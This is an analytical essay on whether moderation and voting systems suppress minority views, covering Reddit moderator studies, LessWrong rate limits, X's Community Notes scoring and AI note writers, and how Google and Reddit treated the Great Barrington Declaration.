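Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, looked for political bias in more than a hundred local subreddits. Their dataset of removed comments covered 1.2 million users. Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, reports that the researchers examined more than 600 million comments in total. The researchers estimated each person's politics from the language of comments and from network analysis of the connections between people. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own.

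The bias depends more on how far apart an individual moderator and commenter are politically than on the four-point gap between the averages. A conservative moderator who deletes liberal comments contributes to it as much as a liberal moderator who deletes conservative ones. Huang told Godfrey that the bias was not limited to one side.

"Significantly" means only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With this much data, even a tiny difference could pass that test, and neither the study's abstract nor Huang's interview gives the size of the bias or explains how the team dealt with the possibility that opposing comments are also ruder. People who post where they are outnumbered may be angrier or get reported more often, so even-handed moderators could also end up removing more of their comments. The study is good evidence that moderators remove more of the comments that oppose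 their politics, but weaker evidence that they do so because of their politics.

Using matched comparisons, Huang and colleagues also found that people whose comments had been removed went on to say less about politics in the same subreddit. Downvotes, by contrast, tend to make people post more, though not necessarily on the same subject. A simulation by Huang's team suggested that the biased removals made the communities more like echo chambers.

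Ashokkumar and colleagues could separate rudeness from opinion because they chose the comments themselves. They recruited Americans online and asked for their position on abortion or gun rights. They also measured identity fusion, which is how far a cause has become part of a person's sense of self, with statements such as "I am one with the pro-life/pro-choice position". Two weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated job, the same people chose whether to keep or delete each comment on a discussion site that had supposedly received complaints about inappropriate posts.

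| Study | Participants | Strongly fused: opposing / agreeing comments removed | Weakly fused: opposing / agreeing comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, 2017 | 223 | 29.6% / 15.8% | 20.7% / 20.4% |
| Abortion, 2019 | 540 | 36.4% / 18.7% | 29.5% / 21.3% |
| Guns, 2020 | 371 | 41.5% / 28.6% | 35.9% / 29.5% |

"Strongly" and "weakly" fused here mean one standard deviation above and below the average. In the 2017 study, which Nautilus reported, weakly fused people treated both sides alike. But in the two later, larger studies, they removed more opposing comments than agreeing ones, by about eight and six percentage points. Fusion seems to increase a bias that people less attached to the cause often have too.

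The gun study gives the clearest comparison of conduct and opinion. The researchers prepared a polite and an insulting version of every comment and showed each participant only one. Participants removed 58% of the insulting versions and 7% of the polite ones, so conduct mattered far more than position. But the bias persisted among polite comments, where each standard deviation of fusion widened the gap between removals of opposing and agreeing comments by about three percentage points, which is large relative to the overall rate of 7%.

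Neither political side was consistently more biased. Opponents of abortion showed more bias in 2017, the two sides were about equal in 2019, and supporters of gun control showed more bias in 2020.

The participants were not Reddit moderators. They had little guidance on what counted as inappropriate and no community to answer to. Real moderators have written rules, which may restrain them. They also volunteer, often because they care about the subject. Nautilus speculates that strongly fused people may be more likely to moderate communities that share their views.

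The debate group on Ravelry had real moderators and several safeguards that Reddit users often lack. Moderators could not join debates they were moderating, usually crossed out offending words instead of deleting them, and were expected to give a reason. Shen and colleagues still found that members with minority views had higher odds of being moderated. Conservative members complained bitterly of bias, so telling members what was moderated and why may not be enough to win their trust.

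Shen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to vague rules. An instruction such as "Behave civilly" lets moderators favour people they agree with without noticing, and lets members think they are more civil than they are. Minority members wrote more posts per person than the majority did, probably because they had fewer allies to help defend their position. The researchers suggest that feeling outnumbered may then affect how these members see the moderators.

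As one remedy, they propose software that shows both the moderator and the post's author similar posts that moderators have sanctioned before. They are warier of letting ordinary members review moderators' decisions, because that would give a minority less protection against the majority.

### The spiral of silence

In Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence, people fear isolation, so they tend to keep quiet when they believe that most others disagree with them. Their view then looks rarer than it is, which gives others who hold it more reason to keep quiet too. Noelle-Neumann allowed that some people speak up however outnumbered they are.

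Existing posts can't show who stayed silent, so Zhao and colleagues surveyed members of political subreddits. They used a language model, GPT-4, to propose topics members might disagree on, with a statement for each side. Members of r/politics and r/worldnews then checked that the topics belonged there. The final eleven topics included abortion rights, universal healthcare and military spending. Participants chose the statement they agreed with, estimated whether most of the subreddit agreed too, and imagined a post on the topic where nobody had yet expressed that view. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to share that view from their main account.

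The analysis used 439 answers from 58 people in twelve subreddits. When participants thought they were in the minority, they said they were likely to share their view in 27.9% of cases. The paper describes the other 72.1% as silence, but participants were answering about an imagined situation, and the 72.1% includes answers at the midpoint, "neither likely nor unlikely". "Minority" also included cases where a participant thought most members were neutral.

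About half of majority views would also go unposted, so being in the minority accounts for only part of the 72.1%. The exact share is unclear because the paper gives the share of majority views that people would probably post as 52.8% in one place and 47.2% in another. The two add up to 100%, so one may be the share that would go unposted. After adjusting for how strongly people held the view, how often they usually posted and other differences, the researchers found that being in the minority lowered willingness to post by 0.76 points on the seven-point scale.

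Even this difference could distort what readers see. Suppose 60% of a subreddit's members hold one view and 40% the other, everyone knows which view is more common, and members post at the rates in the survey. The minority would then write only 26% to 28% of the comments. Newcomers who judged opinion by the comments would think the minority was much smaller than it is, and the spiral could continue.

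Zhao and colleagues found that 74.4% of shared links on r/politics leaned liberal, while only 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. Self-silencing could produce that gap, but so could a few very active liberal members.

Because voting is anonymous, it lets members support a minority view without posting it themselves, but only if someone else posts it first. Participants said they would probably upvote 65.4% of the minority views they agreed with, including about half of those they were unwilling to post.

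The researchers found that people were less willing to express minority views in subreddits with higher removal rates, while their willingness to express majority views hardly changed. They had expected people with minority views to feel safer there, because there would be fewer personal attacks. People were more willing to express minority views in communities they considered diverse. Both results are tentative because the study covered only twelve subreddits. Removals may also not be what makes people quieter, since hostile members could both discourage them from speaking and give moderators more to remove.

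A person who fears the reaction can post from a throwaway account, created to keep the post separate from their usual identity. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that the odds of moderators removing a post or comment were 71.5% higher when it came from a throwaway account, after controlling for the subreddit's activity and the sensitivity of its subject. Spammers and people who intend to break rules also use such accounts, so the figure doesn't show that moderators treat sincere anonymous dissenters unfairly. But the same filters may block dissenters who use throwaway accounts, including the karma minimums that keep new accounts out of many subreddits.

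### Who spoke in six private subreddits

In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) observed how people behaved in online discussions, whereas surveys record what people expect to do. They recruited 520 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits to discuss 20 political topics over four weeks. Participants knew that researchers were watching and filled in surveys every week. They wrote 5,819 comments in response to the discussion prompts, an average of about eleven each, but a small group wrote a large share of them.

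The researchers examined whether people posted at all separately from how many comments they wrote. People who found the discussion toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely to post nothing, but among those who did post, the same perceptions were associated with more comments. The most active participants tended to be men with a strong interest in politics, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*.

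The direction of causation is uncertain. The researchers did not assign anyone to a toxic discussion, and heavy posters may have seen more hostility because they took part in more arguments. Either way, readers see a thread written disproportionately by people willing to tolerate hostility.

One result seems to contradict the spiral of silence. In Oswald's study, people who saw a larger distance between their own opinion and the group's were more active, whereas Zhao's participants said they would speak less when outnumbered. Oswald's participants were paid volunteers in a temporary group and had less to lose than regular members of a real subreddit, which may explain the difference. Being in the minority may also silence many people and make a few unusually talkative. That would fit Ravelry, where minority members wrote more posts each, and Noelle-Neumann's exception for people who speak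 up regardless. A view held by many could then look, in a thread, like a fixation of two or three people.

Oswald and colleagues also tried to broaden participation by offering some participants $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. More of the silent members then commented, though participation remained very unequal. Reminders to stay civil and on topic, combined with stricter spam filters, did not get more of them to comment, but the discussions had little toxicity to begin with. People who had received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to write the next day, and someone whose view the group dislikes will get less of that encouragement.

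### From politics to science

The removal experiment used abortion and guns, topics on which people disagree largely about values. Its results probably apply best to scientific questions that people have tied to their identity or politics, such as vaccines, and less well to questions like the best dose of a cholesterol drug. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* offers some support. It found that people wrote comments discrediting research on the harms of violent video games partly because the findings threatened a group they belonged to. The study concerned what people post, so it does not show that moderators with the same loyalties would delete such research.

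Scientific topics may also be calmer. In Oswald's experiment, the debates on climate and the economy were more relaxed than those on Gaza, gender or gun control. If hostility keeps people quiet, calmer discussions should silence fewer of them. But the experiment used small groups with researchers present, and a climate thread on a large public subreddit may be far less polite.

Zhao and colleagues wanted their survey to cover opinions that members considered acceptable, so they dropped 74 answers in which participants thought a view should not appear on the subreddit. The survey was therefore not designed to measure a kind of silence that matters more in science. For example, someone who doubts vaccine safety may stay silent because the community regards the doubt as misinformation.

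There is little direct evidence from health and science forums. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Wadden and others on mental health discussions, which found that people were more likely to post, and more willing to share vulnerable messages, in moderated spaces. Moderation can therefore encourage people to discuss health, at least when they need protection from cruelty more than freedom to dispute a diagnosis. In a case closer to contested science, Reddit moderators removed links to the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against lockdowns that Kulldorff co-wrote, but one case can't show how often moderators remove scientific dissent.

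A fair test for viewpoint bias in a science subreddit would also need a different comparison from the political studies. If moderators require a published source for every medical claim, they will remove more comments from people whose position has little published support. Researchers would therefore have to check whether moderators also remove unsourced comments that agree with the consensus. They could collect comments before moderators act, as *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* did, and ask specialists to judge the sourcing without knowing which comments moderators had removed.

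## Voting designs meant to protect unpopular views: r/unpopularopinion, LessWrong and Community Notes

Votes bury dissent on Reddit mainly because people upvote what they agree with. Some online communities have tried to make votes measure something other than agreement. Moderators of the subreddit r/unpopularopinion ask members to upvote opinions they disagree with. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, readers cast one vote on whether a comment is worth having and another on whether they agree with it. Community Notes, the correction system on X, publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

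### Upvoting what you disagree with

For *Subreddit r/unpopularopinion* (2019), Eom, Hoang and Oei observed the forum for three months in early 2019, when it had more than 400,000 subscribers, and interviewed seven regular members and three moderators. Under the forum's rules, members were supposed to upvote opinions that were well written and unpopular or controversial, and to downvote those that were popular or badly written. The moderators let each voter decide what counted as unpopular.

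Popular opinions reached the front page anyway. One member didn't know about the rule and upvoted whatever he agreed with. Another followed half of it, upvoting well-written posts he disagreed with but not downvoting popular ones. He had posted "China is not a dystopian state" during a wave of anti-China posts, and thought that even members of this forum couldn't resist downvoting what they disagreed with. A third said that people upvoted opinions they held and believed everyone else rejected.

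A survey of r/unpopularopinion found that 77% of its users were male, 71% were white and 74% were under 25. A view common among young white men can therefore be unpopular in society but still easily win support there. Eom and colleagues conclude that the forum, which was meant to break the spiral of silence, created a new one for members outside this group.

Moderators couldn't enforce the rule because votes are anonymous. A reminder used to appear when a user pointed at the voting buttons, but Reddit's redesigned site and mobile app dropped it, so the moderators had a bot post one at the top of each thread. Posts with enough upvotes also appeared on r/all, Reddit's site-wide feed, where people who had never heard of the rule voted as they would anywhere else.

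This is so damaging because posts expressing a minority opinion get a positive score only if more than half of voters follow the rule, however small the minority. Suppose 30% of voters share an opinion and 40% of voters on each side follow the rule. The upvotes come from the rule-breakers who agree (18% of all voters) and the rule-followers who disagree (28%). That makes 46%, so the post ends up with a negative score. If 60% follow the rule, upvotes rise to 54% and the score is positive, but the post is then shown to a crowd that mostly doesn't follow the rule.

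Even if everyone on r/unpopularopinion followed the voting rule, it wouldn't help science much. Posts would still be ranked by how many people agree with them, only in reverse, so a claim that the Earth is flat would rank above a doubt that half of all specialists share. The request for good writing would be the only check on the flat-Earth claim.

### Approval and agreement on LessWrong

LessWrong readers can cast two separate votes on a comment. The main vote means "I want to see more of this" or "less of this", and it changes the comment's karma and position. The other vote records agreement or disagreement and, according to a site announcement quoted in *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, doesn't affect karma or the order of comments. A reader can therefore upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. Posts have only the main vote.

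The separation works only if readers keep the two judgements apart. One user complained that when a comment states an unfamiliar fact, people mark it as wrong, and others see the disagreement and downvote it. Some users liked the prospect of high karma with low agreement, since it would mean they had added something new, but one found a disagreement score more discouraging than a downvote because it seemed to mark the author as an outsider. If many people feel that way, a vote designed to protect dissenters could lead some of them to comment less.

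LessWrong also gives more weight to votes from users with more karma. According to the site's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, which counts for one point from a newcomer, six from someone with 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and sixteen at 500,000. A strong downvote from one user with 25,000 karma can therefore cancel the upvotes of ten newcomers.

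Giving more weight to votes from people with a lot of karma strengthens the majority if the community gave them that karma partly for sharing its opinions. The usual defence of weighting is that these people have shown good judgement and are unlikely to be fake accounts.

### Posting limits

LessWrong collapses low-scoring comments, much as Reddit does, and restricts the users who write them more systematically. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* lists the rate limits as of January 2025. "Recent karma" is the net score of a user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding the user's own votes.

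| User's record | Comments allowed |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day |
| Total karma −1 or lower | 1 a day |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, and total karma below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower, from at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower, from at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
| Recent karma −15 or lower, from at least 4 downvoters, and total karma 500 or lower | 1 every 3 days |
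| Karma of −30 or lower in the past month, from at least 5 downvoters, and total karma −1 or lower | 1 a week |

Similar limits apply to posts, down to one every four weeks.

Weighted votes can trigger these limits quickly. A user with 1,500 karma might have scored two points on each of their last 19 comments. If four people with 25,000 karma each strongly downvote the next comment, it scores −40 and the user's recent karma falls to −2. The user can then write only three comments a day, at least an hour apart.

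The moderators limit users mostly for practical reasons. They were spending about 20 minutes a day reviewing new and downvoted users, and found it draining to decide each time whether to step in. They also cite an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, argues that a few poor contributors can ruin a forum because the best members, who have other places to go, leave first. A limit is milder than a ban, and a newcomer limited by mistake can try again the next day.

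*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* also responds to the complaint that people are downvoted for disagreeing. It says that good contrarian posts usually do very well, and that those who complain have mostly argued badly or repeated old points without addressing the standard rebuttals. One example is Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. That critique was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site.

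But in the same answer, the moderators concede that low-quality posts are usually somewhat upvoted if they support the site's consensus and somewhat downvoted if they oppose it. That is viewpoint bias, and the posting limits add a second penalty. The moderators accept that people can reasonably ask whether this is fair, but they think the downvoted posts deserve their scores. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why equally weak posts that support the consensus aren't downvoted too.

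A user called omnizoid made the dissenters' case in *the commenting restrictions on lesswrong seem bad*, a discussion started after the system restricted omnizoid's commenting following a post that attacked Yudkowsky's reliability. omnizoid accepted that members found many of these views dumb, and objected only to a system that made them hard to communicate. One reader called the downvoting "pretty tribalistic", and another thought the system existed to silence Yudkowsky's critics while feigning objectivity. A member defended the restriction on the grounds that omnizoid had brought back arguments most long-standing members had dismissed years before. A moderator agreed with the restriction but admitted that people get more downvotes on "tribally-loaded topics".

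Another complaint, closer to contested science, came from a user who said the system had restricted them for a correct technical claim that readers lacked the background to judge. The moderator thought the system probably shouldn't have limited this person, but said that cranks also make technical-looking claims, and that too many cranks drive away people doing real work. Neither had a solution. Voters who can't tell an expert from a crank will sometimes downvote the expert, and a separate agreement vote doesn't change that.

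The moderators fixed some faults. Downvotes on well-liked comments used to count towards the required number of downvoters, so a single angry opponent could do the rest of the damage. They changed the rule to count only people who had downvoted comments with a negative total. They also announced that users could comment freely under their own posts, although the January 2025 list still includes exceptions.

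Nobody seems to have measured systematically how critical posts fare on LessWrong. In *Meta*, a user had the impression that fairly good comments earned solid karma if they were orthodox, but only zero to two points if they weren't. *How can we get more and better LW contrarians?* argued that the site had too few good critics, but didn't blame groupthink, and its writer felt that members valued the writer's own criticisms almost too highly. The most celebrated critiques came from people the community already respected, so their reception is weak evidence of how an unknown critic with a decent argument would do. The agreement vote would make a proper test possible. Outsiders could rate comments for quality without seeing any votes, and researchers could then compare the karma of equally good comments that members agreed and disagreed with.

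### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers on X rate each other's proposed notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then tries to predict every rating from a few numbers:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean, and i_u, the rater intercept, is how generous rater u is in general. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is how helpful raters find the note after adjusting for the other terms.

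The software calculates positions on the viewpoint scale from who rates which notes alike, without any preset meaning for the scale. The positions match left and right fairly well. The software penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can and the remainder to the note itself.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 to be published, and it must pass some further checks. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

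Suppose 90 raters from camp A and ten from camp B rate two notes. Camp A sits at +0.8 on the viewpoint scale and camp B at −0.8, the overall mean is 0.2, and every rater is equally generous, so the rater intercepts are zero. Everyone in camp A calls the partisan note helpful and everyone in camp B rejects it. The model has to satisfy two equations:

0.2 + i_n + 0.8 × f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − 0.8 × f_n = 0

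Adding them gives i_n = 0.3, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.625, so the partisan note fails both tests. If 70% of each camp finds a note helpful, ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so the factor is zero and the intercept is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

| | Camp A | Camp B | All raters | Intercept | Factor | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% helpful | 0% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.63 | No |
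| Shared note | 70% helpful | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

A headcount would choose the partisan note. Under the bridging rule, camp A could recruit another 900 raters and still not get it published.

This example leaves out the penalties, which also hold back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that they act like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. With k real ratings, the intercept shrinks to k/(k + 9) of its full value, so the shared note needs about 36 ratings before it reaches 0.40.

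### Accuracy, delay and unpublished notes

In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, medical professionals checked a sample of published notes on COVID-19 vaccines and judged nearly all of them accurate. Laprevotte gives the share as 98%, while Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) give it as 97% in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The study checked only notes that X had published, so it can't show how many accurate notes the rule held back.

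X never publishes most proposed notes. Laprevotte puts the published share at 9%, and cites research in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one published. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X published 27.2% of notes on scams, 9.0% on COVID-19 and vaccines, 8.7% on climate and 6.7% on immigration. Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Earlier studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement was over by then.

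The share is also low because many notes get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every check except the intercept. About a third had enough support on average but lacked ratings. Most of those would never get enough, since 69% of the older ones received no further ratings from qualified raters after three days.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes X has already published. In a test on notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 more notes. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen raters, and they called 85.8% of these additional notes helpful, against 86.5% for notes that only X's own system had chosen. But the rule would make the system easier to game. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published,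 up from 4.0%. Under the present system, however, one established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted.

The model's single viewpoint scale causes a problem that matters more for science. Left-wing and right-wing raters may both distrust health agencies, but the model can't record that separately from their politics. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two scales. The first still matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine had the most extreme scores on it.

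They then checked whether a rater's position on the second scale just reflected the topic. They estimated raters' positions without notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of the excluded notes. For COVID-19, the second scale improved the predictions more than the first did. So there seems to be a second kind of disagreement that carries over between topics, though the test can't confirm that it is about trust.

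That disagreement keeps notes hidden. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second scale to the model wouldn't be enough to get the most divisive notes published, because their intercepts stay low, and some may really be less helpful. X would have to decide whether a vaccine note needs support from people who distrust health agencies. Requiring that support would leave even more false claims about vaccines uncorrected, but dropping the requirement would let people who trust the agencies get corrections published over the objections of those who don't.

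### AI writers and other platforms

X has tried to get more notes by letting AI write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them, and X opened the system to AI writers on those terms in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that by June 2026 X's own AI writer was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined.

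In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), X published 13.07% of the notes from an independent AI writer and 18.02% of those written by people. The AI writer's published notes also took longer to qualify, a median of 7.38 hours against 5.90. Raters rejected a smaller share of its notes outright, 1.12% against 4.13%. It submitted notes later than people did, so they collected fewer ratings, which the scoring penalises.

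AI writers may make notes on contested science rarer as a share of the total. X lets an AI writer submit up to 50 notes a day if its success rate is 10%, and up to 500 if the rate is 20%. X's own AI writer starts with the posts it predicts are likely to get a published note, and deletes notes that are doing badly. This system saves volunteers' time, but it also rewards AI writers for choosing posts about scams over posts about vaccines. Miller and colleagues find that on 30% of posts with published notes, all of those notes are still written by people.

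Other companies have copied the design. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes based on X's published algorithm. YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features. Meta's version publishes only 6% of proposed notes and is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries, according to a March 2026 document from its Oversight Board that Laprevotte cites.

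### What happens to a correct minority

Community Notes shows a note only if raters on both sides support it. If a minority is right and the majority wrong, the majority can't attach a note to the minority's posts without help from the minority's raters. Twitter's staff needed no such help when they labelled Kulldorff's tweet. Neither side can use Community Notes to remove the other's posts. But the same rule keeps the minority's own notes hidden, so the minority can't use them to correct the majority.

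Miller and colleagues cite studies finding that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and that the odds of authors deleting the post roughly doubled. Readers and authors, not the company, make those choices, but a dissenter whom both camps wrongly corrected would still lose much of their audience.

The rule can also weaken a minority inside the system. New contributors may write notes only after they have helped five notes reach a verdict, as *Community Notes* (2025) explains. The final round of scoring leaves out raters whose helpfulness score is below 0.66, according to Community Notes' *contributor scores* (X's documentation, as archived in 2024). *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that people who called a note helpful can lose standing if it ends up classed as not helpful, and puts the cut-off at an intercept of −0.05.

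The effect on a correct minority depends on how its members are divided between the camps. If they make up the whole of camp B in the earlier example, a note they all like and camp A rejects has an intercept of 0.3, which is too low to publish but far above −0.05. The note is classed as neither helpful nor not helpful, and no rater loses standing. If they instead make up a tenth of each camp, perhaps because they know the subject, the note's average rating is 0.1 in both camps and its intercept is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The software classes the note as not helpful and may count that verdict against the only raters who got it right. If this happens often enough, their ratings stop counting.

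The bridging rule therefore protects a large political bloc better than a few specialists scattered across both sides, and new scientific findings usually start with such specialists. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a proposal by Alimohammadi and colleagues to weight raters by their past reliability instead of how often they agree with others. That could help when someone can later check the answer, but in an open dispute nobody yet knows which raters were reliable.

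## The Great Barrington Declaration on Google, Reddit, YouTube and Twitter

The Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter against lockdowns, was one of the most disputed documents of the pandemic. Martin Kulldorff wrote it with Sunetra Gupta, who models infectious diseases at the University of Oxford, and Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist then at Stanford University. They signed it in Massachusetts on 4 October 2020, five months before Twitter labelled Kulldorff's tweet about vaccines. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, sponsored the declaration.

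Within days, supporters said Google and Reddit had hidden the declaration. YouTube later removed a video featuring its authors, and Twitter secretly limited Bhattacharya's account. The evidence is much stronger for some of these actions than for others.

### What the declaration proposed

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya's *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm, including missed childhood vaccinations, fewer cancer screenings and worse mental health, and that the working class and the young bore most of it. It also pointed out that the virus was more than a thousand times deadlier for the old and infirm than for the young. It therefore proposed "focused protection", under which people at low risk would return to normal life at once, with schools, offices and restaurants open, and build up immunity by catching the virus.

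Meanwhile, society would shield those most likely to die. Nursing homes would use staff who had already had the infection and would often test everyone else who came in. Retired people living at home would have groceries delivered and would meet relatives outdoors. This would continue until the population reached herd immunity, which the declaration defines as the point where the rate of new infections is stable. The declaration says a vaccine could help, but that the plan doesn't depend on one.

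Most public health leaders who responded were scathing. The head of the World Health Organization called letting the virus run free "simply unethical". Other scientists signed a rival letter, the John Snow Memorandum, which rejected any strategy that relied on immunity from natural infection. In *COVID-19 herd immunity in the absence of a vaccine*, Khalife and VanGennep (2021) doubted that natural infection could achieve herd immunity and argued that trying to reach it this way would impose a large burden on society. They also pointed to dozens of countries that were containing the virus.

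The main practical objection was to the plan's reliance on shielding vulnerable people. Yvonne Maldonado, an epidemiologist at Stanford, estimated that 40% of Americans had an elevated risk of dying from COVID-19, so the plan would have meant keeping them apart from the other 60%. William Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said the plan would drive up infections among the young, and that vulnerable people would be in the most danger when those infections peaked.

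Qualified researchers took both sides, so this was an open dispute, but the declaration's authors seem to have been in a small minority. Signatures are a poor guide to the size of that minority, because anyone could sign online, people chose their own category from a list, and some gave joke names. *Covid-19* (2020), a news report in the medical journal BMJ, counted almost 6,300 medical practitioners and public health scientists who had signed by 7 October, and the total across all categories later passed 900,000.

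*Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse* found that almost all the public health figures covered by British and American media agreed that natural herd immunity was an ineffective strategy. This is better evidence of expert opinion, but it isn't a poll. If journalists had stopped quoting dissenting experts, as some dissenters say they did, the coverage would have made experts seem more united than they were.

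The dispute involved value judgments, such as how many months of schooling are worth a given risk of death, as well as factual questions, such as whether a country can keep the virus out of nursing homes while it spreads among the young. *The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience* argues that the debate over a "herd immunity strategy" misdescribed the disagreement, because every strategy arrives at herd immunity through some mixture of infection and vaccination. The two camps had not settled their argument when vaccines arrived. *The COVID-19 pandemic*, an essay on the dispute, observes that the idea of letting the infection spread then lost its importance.

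### Google's search results

On 9 October 2020, four days after the declaration was published, NNPP (2020) asked on Google's help forum why a British search no longer found it, in *OK yesterday, but why is 'Great Barrington Declaration' now not being found*. On 12 October the online magazine Spiked accused Google of censorship. According to Myers, in *Why has Google censored the Great Barrington Declaration?*, most users in English-speaking countries who searched for the declaration by name got critical articles instead. These included pieces in the Guardian, Wired and Byline Times, and a story about pranksters who had signed under names such as "Dr Johnny Bananas".

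The next day, the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2020) reported that the declaration was no longer the top result on Google but still was on competing search engines. The group and Article 19, a free-expression campaign group, wrote to ask Google whether it had done anything. The New American's *Big Tech Censors Declaration From Epidemiologists Calling for End to Lockdowns* quotes a Breitbart report that articles critical of the declaration had come first in searches at the weekend, and adds that Google has relented after a backlash.

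These accounts are good evidence that the declaration fell in Google's results for several days, at least for some users. They don't show that anyone at Google made it fall. Myers writes that Google "decided" to cover up the scientists' view, but cites no internal document or company source. *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* (Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless states as fact that Google altered its search algorithm to reduce the declaration's exposure, citing only Myers.

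In a letter to Republican members of Congress the following March, Google explained its ranking in general terms and did not address the declaration's fall in the rankings. Google (2021) said that it removes links only in very limited circumstances, such as spam or legal obligations, and that it ranks pages by hundreds of factors, including relevance, recency and signs of expertise and trustworthiness. For news, it said it can also consider how many organisations are covering a story. The company wrote, "Political viewpoint is not a factor in our algorithm".

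Ranking of this kind could have pushed the declaration down without anyone intervening. Its website was a few days old, and by the end of the first week well-known newspapers had published articles about it with the same words in their headlines. Google also reported making more than 4,500 improvements to Search in 2020, an average of over twelve a day, so a software change that week would not by itself be suspicious.

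Someone who types a document's exact name usually wants to read it, and other search engines still put the declaration first. Google's result was therefore poor, whatever caused it. Google's denial of political bias also doesn't rule out treating medical positions differently, since Google favours health pages that agree with expert consensus.

The John Snow Memorandum would have been a good comparison for testing viewpoint bias. If critical articles also displaced that letter from the top of searches for its name during its first week, the cause was probably how Google ranks new pages. The case against Google would be much stronger if the memorandum stayed on top. None of the accusations includes this comparison, so they don't establish whether Google was biased.

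On epistemic bias, a page of mostly critical articles probably reflected expert opinion better than a page of supportive ones would have. But it represented the dispute badly if readers couldn't easily find what the experts were criticising. Stories about fake signatures also don't help readers judge whether shielding would work.

### Two coronavirus forums on Reddit

Myers also reported that the two most popular pandemic subreddits, r/COVID-19 and r/coronavirus, had removed links to the declaration. Moderators of r/coronavirus, which had 2.3 million members, called it spam. The New American quotes two rules that Reddit moderators gave as reasons. The first required links to a "primary scientific source", which could be peer-reviewed research, a preprint from an established server, or research or a report by a government or another reputable organisation. The second banned spam and promotional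 material, including repeated posts of the same thing.

The declaration does not fit the first rule well because it is an open letter that presents no data and cites no studies. The New American objects that it is an original statement by three leading epidemiologists, but that makes it a primary source for what they believe, and the rule requires primary sources of evidence. The phrase "other reputable organisations" still leaves moderators some discretion. They could accept a medical association's statement and reject one sponsored by a free-market think tank, and their own views might affect which organisations they consider reputable.

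The spam rule is a weaker reason for the removals. Many people probably tried to post the declaration in its first week, and moderators could reasonably delete duplicates, but that doesn't explain removing every copy.

Medical organisations and groups of scientists published open letters condemning the declaration. These letters were also statements of opinion, but evidence is again missing on whether the moderators removed links to them. If they did, they applied a rule about sourcing; otherwise, they treated the declaration worse because of its position.

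The effect on what readers learned depends on the forum. A subreddit that accepts only research doesn't misrepresent the research by leaving out a letter. In a more general forum, removing the declaration could make a real dispute among scientists hard to see, especially if moderators also deleted conversations about it. Myers mentions only links, while The New American says that Reddit deleted "posts about the Declaration", which could mean links or discussions.

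Volunteer moderators made these removals, though both Myers and The New American describe them as censorship by Reddit. The company was more permissive. In August 2021 it refused several moderators' request to remove COVID-19 misinformation and said it would let users question vaccines and masks. "Dissent is a part of Reddit and the foundation of democracy," the company said (Vanian, 2021, *Reddit defends allowing COVID-19 misinformation to spread on its forums*).

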